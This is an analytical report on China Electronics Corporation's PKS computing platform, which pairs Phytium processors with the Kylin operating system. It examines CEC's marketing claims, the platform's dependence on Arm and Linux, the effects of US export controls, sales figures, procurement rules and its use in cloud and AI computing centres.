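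Both studies evaluate test methods, so they don't show that PKS computers are faster or easier to use than others. The first suggests that the computers still had compatibility problems that conventional testing had missed. The researchers worked for CEC, its Hainan research institute and an affiliated software company, so they had an interest in the outcome, but also good access to the machines and a reason to find faults before customers did.

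An evaluator would have to attack the security layer to test it. The basic tests would be to alter each start-up component in turn, install old but correctly signed firmware, and exploit a flaw in an approved program while the TPCM is running. The evaluator would also need to take over the user's system and try to deceive the TPCM through the shared memory. Useful results would include how many attacks the computer detected, how long each detection took, how often harmless software set off an alarm, and how much the checks slowed the computer.

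## How has CEC promoted PKS, and do its claims hold up?

CEC promotes PKS as Chinese technology that the state can rely on. Its slogans have changed several times since 2019, and some of its newest publicity leaves out the name PKS.

### From "Chinese architecture" to "advanced computing"

CEC presented its 2019 standard as having "completely independent intellectual property". By September 2020 a newspaper had used the phrase "Chinese architecture" in a headline about CEC's cloud launch. CEC's cloud unit, 中国电子云, wrote in its 2021 brochure that peers in China and abroad used this name for the PK system, but didn't identify any of them.

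In April 2021 Chen Ximing used the term "autonomous secure computing system". According to 张, he also said it would offer the world a "Chinese solution". That December CEC held a conference in Tianjin on "PKS secure, advanced, green computing", and the cloud unit put the same three adjectives on the cover of its next brochure.

In that brochure, from May 2022, 中国电子云 explains the newer adjectives. It calls its cloud advanced because of Phytium's Arm architecture and modern cloud software, and green because of Arm processors, flash storage and careful allocation of resources. It gives no energy measurements.

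CEC's cloud unit also says that the PK system is on par with the leading international architectures. Phytium was more modest in its 2020 white paper, which compared its newest server processor, the 64-core S2500, with Intel's Xeon Gold 5118, a 12-core chip from 2017. Phytium did progress quickly, though. In a 2019 database test, 21 servers with its FT-2000+/64 processor matched the speed that 140 servers with an older Phytium chip had reached in 2017.

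Publicity from 2025 and 2026 emphasizes domestic production more. Phytium (2025) advertised "100% full domestic production" for a safety controller it developed with the automation company HollySys for petrochemical plants. In June 2026, Phytium described its new products with China Greatwall as "fully independent". China Greatwall (中国长城, 2026) summed up its strategy for 2025 as building an "autonomous computing product chain" from chip to device.

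环球网's *自主筑基 智启未来 2026智博会中国电子亮点抢先看* (2026), a preview of CEC's stand at a Tianjin trade fair in May, uses the terms "advanced computing system" and "full-stack" autonomy. It lists a Phytium server processor, a Kylin operating system and a China Greatwall AI computer among the planned launches, but doesn't use the name PKS. CEC may have wanted a broader label that also covers AI, but one preview is too little evidence to conclude that it has retired the PKS name.

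### State policy as a selling point

Both cloud brochures have a double page on President Xi Jinping. CEC's cloud unit, 中国电子云, says he visited CEC four times between 2015 and 2020. The captions describe three visits: to an exhibition stand in December 2015, a display factory in Chengdu in February 2018, and Tianjin in January 2019. The unit quotes Xi as telling staff that they were solving a national "chokepoint" problem and should keep core technology in their own hands.

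Only the Tianjin caption mentions Phytium and Kylin, and all three visits came before the earliest known use of the name PKS. Xi's remarks are good evidence that the leadership supports CEC's aim, but they are not evidence of how well the computers work.

CEC also connects PKS with two national programmes. "Cyberpower", which CEC includes in its mission statement, is the goal of making China a leading power in digital technology. "Digital China" covers the digitalisation of government and the economy. At the Tianjin conference, Chen called PKS the main technology and basic platform for building Digital China, 环球网 reported.

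According to 环球网's *聚势聚能 共擎共飞* (2021), the Tianjin city government hosted the conference with CEC, and the city's cyberspace, planning and state-assets offices helped to organise it. Tianjin's Binhai New Area district is a founder of Phytium, so the city was promoting a local investment as well as a national policy.

CEC has a similar connection in Guangdong, where it and its cloud unit invested in a company called Digital Guangdong in December 2021. They planned to use the company to build a model of digital government for the country. Kylin Software's test centre in Guangzhou is also a test centre for the province's digital government, according to the centre's guide for software makers. An outside supplier would find it hard to match the access to customers that such ties give CEC.

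### How independent are the processor and the operating system?

CEC's strongest argument for independence is that Phytium designs its own processor cores. The 2020 white paper lists four generations of cores, from the FTC-660 to the FTC-663, and describes the company's approach as combining independent innovation in core technology with an open industry.

Phytium treats Arm as an advantage. To show how actively programmers maintain Linux for different architectures, it counted maintenance entries in version 5.3.7 of the kernel:

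| Architecture | Entries |
|---|---|
| 64-bit Arm | 1,468 |
| x86 | 1,329 |
| PowerPC | 879 |
| MIPS | 310 |
| SPARC | 114 |
| Alpha | 64 |

It argues that a little-used architecture gradually loses operating system support, which makes software expensive to develop and port. This is a good reason to choose Arm, but the benefit comes from work that programmers worldwide do for a foreign architecture.

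Phytium's permanent licence protects its right to design Armv8 processors but doesn't automatically cover later versions of Arm, which might require a new agreement. Its newer products still rely on Arm. 陈's *国产CPU首次在5G扩皮基站实现规模化应用* reports that all five winners of a China Mobile tender for small 5G base stations used a Phytium processor with the Arm instruction set, and calls the processor a "Chinese chip".

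Kylin's dependence on Linux is less risky. Anyone may use and change the Linux kernel under its free licence, so a foreign government would find it hard to take existing versions away from Kylin. If Kylin lost contact with the kernel's international developers, though, its own staff would have to find and fix more of the faults.

The rest of the software also has foreign origins. Tang places the free compiler GCC and Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm, at the base of a diagram of the PKS ecosystem. The million or so mobile apps that Phytium counts as compatible were written for Google's Android.

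CEC's claims about control are stronger. In the 2022 brochure, 中国电子云 lists China Greatwall as a supplier of firmware for both the computer and its management chip, and 可信华泰 as a supplier of trusted-computing products. CEC can inspect and change this code without a foreign company's permission. Buyers of computers with foreign firmware often can't, which matters considerably to a government worried about hidden backdoors.

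### What the US restrictions did

A company that controls a chip's design still needs a way to make the chip. Phytium relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and US export controls disrupted that arrangement in 2021.

The US Department of Commerce added Phytium and six Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List, effective 8 April 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says they were listed because they had acquired American items for activities that supported China's military, its military modernisation or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The notice doesn't specify which of these applied to Phytium.

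Anyone supplying Phytium with an item covered by US export regulations now needed a licence. None of the usual exceptions applied, and officials would normally refuse applications. Shipments already on their way could go ahead if they had previously been allowed without a licence. The rule didn't stop Chinese customers from buying Phytium's processors or cancel Phytium's Arm licence. Neither CEC nor Kylin was among the seven organisations.

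Chen gave his speech about the "autonomous secure computing system" on 9 April, one day after the rule took effect. Zhang's report of the speech doesn't mention the rule.

The effect on chip supply was quick. *US-China tech war*, a South China Morning Post report (Feng and Pan, 2021), cites a person familiar with the matter who said TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium but would complete earlier ones. TSMC declined to comment on the orders and said it would follow the export rules. According to the report, Phytium would have to supply its server products from a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese manufacturers could not yet produce in bulk.

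The report cites only one anonymous source for the suspension, but investors reacted as if it were true, and Alchip, a Taiwanese company that designed chips for Phytium, lost a quarter of its value. Wccftech's *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm After Report Claimed It Supplied TSMC's Chips* describes Alchip as the intermediary that obtained the chips from TSMC. Alchip's finance chief said Phytium had declared in an agreement that its products were not for military use.

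TSMC later told mainland customers that it would stop accepting orders for chips made with 7-nanometre or smaller processes from 11 November 2024, according to reports cited in Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*.

Phytium has nevertheless continued to sell processors, including more than 130,000 for a state-owned bank in 2026. It must have had a large stockpile, another manufacturer or both. In its announcements of October 2025 and June 2026, it doesn't name the factory that makes its chips. The claim of "100% full domestic production" may therefore be true of the HollySys controller, but Phytium supports it mainly by saying that the operating system, programming software and firmware are home-grown.

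The restrictions hurt CEC's supply but made its message more convincing, because they confirmed the danger that PKS was supposed to remove. They also showed that PKS had not yet removed it.

### Sales targets and partner counts

In July 2020 China Greatwall planned to build up to 4 million PCs with Phytium and Kylin by the end of the year. The target looked unrealistic even then. Yang gives annual capacities of 300,000 PCs each for the plants in Tianjin and Yantai, which had only just started production. China Greatwall was setting up ten production centres that year. Even if all ten had the same capacity and had started in July, they could have built only about 1.25 million PCs in the remaining five months.

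Later market figures make the target look even less plausible. *从"好用"走向"爱用" 兆芯将推新一代服务器* (崔, 2026) cites estimates from the consultancy 亿欧 that shipments of desktop processors to key sectors rose from about 2 million in 2022 to about 4 million in 2024. It puts the share of Zhaoxin, a Chinese maker of x86 processors, at around 40 percent. If that share applied in 2024, all other suppliers, including Phytium, shipped about 2.4 million in total that year.

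The comparison isn't exact, because the article gives finance, education and energy as examples of key sectors and may not count government offices. But one manufacturer could have reached 4 million in 2020 only if the government market had been enormous.

Kylin's parent company, China Software, isn't yet profitable. Quartr's *China National Software & Service Company (600536) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of 5.10 billion yuan, down 1.84 percent, and a net loss of 41.41 million yuan, about 90 percent smaller than a year earlier. These results also include the company's government software business, so they don't show how much Kylin earned or how much of that came from computers with Phytium processors.

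CEC's partner figures rose much faster:

| Date | Source | Partner companies | Compatible products |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Tang | More than 400 | Not given |
| Autumn 2020 | Phytium | More than 1,000 | More than 2,400 programs and peripherals, some still in progress |
| April 2021 | Chen, in 张 | More than 2,000 | More than 50,000 |

The reported number of products grew about twentyfold in roughly half a year, most likely because Phytium and CEC counted different things. Chen's figure covers the whole PK system and may include separate versions of the same product, or products tested on Kylin with another company's processor.

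A long list also doesn't mean that many people use the products. Phytium's list of desktop software has more than a dozen entries from one security company, Topsec, alongside everyday programs such as WeChat and the shopping service Taobao. A software maker can get a product onto Kylin's list by running the tests itself and sending in a report, which Kylin's staff check, sometimes by video. This is a sensible way to find compatibility problems, but the length of the list measures the choice of software available rather than sales.

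### Does the state buy PKS or its parts?

Chinese procurement rules treat the operating system as a separate product. *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）* (2023), the government procurement standard for operating systems, requires both desktop and server systems to support five processor families: Arm, LoongArch, MIPS, SW64 and x86. Buyers can specify which they need. If a buyer later switches families, the supplier must provide new installation media free of charge.

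A version of Kylin that ran only on Phytium's processors would fail this requirement. The standard therefore pushes CEC to loosen the connection between Phytium and Kylin that it advertises. The standard also accepts Linux as a normal basis for a government system, requiring Linux-based desktop systems to be compatible with kernel version 5.4 and Linux-based server systems with version 4.19.

Party and government bodies from township level upwards must require an operating system that has passed the state's security and reliability evaluation. Buyers can look up the results on the websites of two state testing centres. The approval covers only the operating system, not PKS as a whole.

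The S in PKS has even less support in the standard. None of the standard's 173 items for desktop systems calls for a TPCM or a trusted software base, although the items do cover Chinese encryption algorithms, access control and audit logs. A buyer could still ask for trusted computing when ordering the hardware.

Kylin's business reflects these rules. Kylin benefits from sales on processors made by Phytium's rivals, though these sales do not help PKS. Its Guangzhou centre tests software on processors from Phytium, Huawei, Loongson, Hygon and Zhaoxin. In July 2026 openKylin (2026), an open-source community connected with Kylin, announced that it was working with Hygon on a "full-stack" base for AI computing.

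Phytium also wins contracts without the full PKS combination. The China Mobile base stations are one example. Another may be the airport departure system launched in Urumqi in February 2026, which Phytium called a "heart transplant" for civil aviation. Both are evidence of demand for Phytium's processors, but not that the customers bought PKS.

### PKS in cloud and AI computing centres

CEC was an early customer of its own cloud. By 2021 it had moved seven of its application systems to the cloud, according to 中国电子云. Tang describes a group-wide expenses platform and a cloud that runs Kylin virtual machines on China Greatwall servers.

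A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, which makes it somewhat slower. Phytium measured this slowdown on an FT-2000+/64 server, using two processor cores. Compiling the Linux kernel took 735 seconds in a virtual machine and 683 seconds directly on the server. Overall, Phytium reports losses of about 3 percent for computing and memory and 7 percent for input and output. These losses are reasonable for a cloud service, but Phytium doesn't say whether any trusted-computing functions were running.

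CEC's cloud unit, 中国电子云 (China Electronics Cloud), planned 100 sites by 2025. In 2021 it had national centres in Beijing and Wuhan and a backup centre in Shanghai. In May 2022 it still named only Beijing and Wuhan as national centres. By then it claimed more than 400 customers, including the national pipeline company and the city of Suining, where its cloud connected over 40 government departments. It also said its platform was the first with PKS and entirely domestic hardware and software to pass the Cyberspace Administration's cloud security assessment at the "enhanced" level.

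It is not known how many of those customers use PKS, because the unit also offers clouds with other processors. At the Tianjin conference, which was meant to promote PKS, the unit's executive president, Ma Jin, argued that the PKS ecosystem alone could not meet the needs of digital cities. According to 环球网, he said the unit therefore combined chips from several manufacturers in one pool.

CEC-linked engineers extended the idea to AI in October 2024. *Overall architecture design of secure and dependable computing infrastructure*, by Yang Yuanjin, He Gang and Ruan Zhicheng, proposes a computing centre that combines cloud services, high-performance computing, edge computing and AI. The three parts of the centre's security are compliance with Classified Protection 2.0, domestic technology and trusted computing. The paper lists PKS as a keyword, and its authors are from two companies with China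 Electronics in their names.

The design combines different kinds of processors, as is usual in AI centres. Most AI calculations run on specialised accelerators, while general-purpose processors such as Phytium's manage the work. PKS could check the software on the managing computers, but the checks would also have to cover the accelerators, which have their own firmware and memory. The abstract describes an architecture and contains no measurements from a working centre.

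The fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), LingKun in Shenzhen, runs "Kylin OS" and reaches 2,198 petaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion calculations per second. Its processors are called LX2, a name outside Phytium's S series of server chips, and the entry for the operating system gives no company name. Even if the software is CEC's Kylin, this evidence isn't enough to count the machine as a PKS installation.
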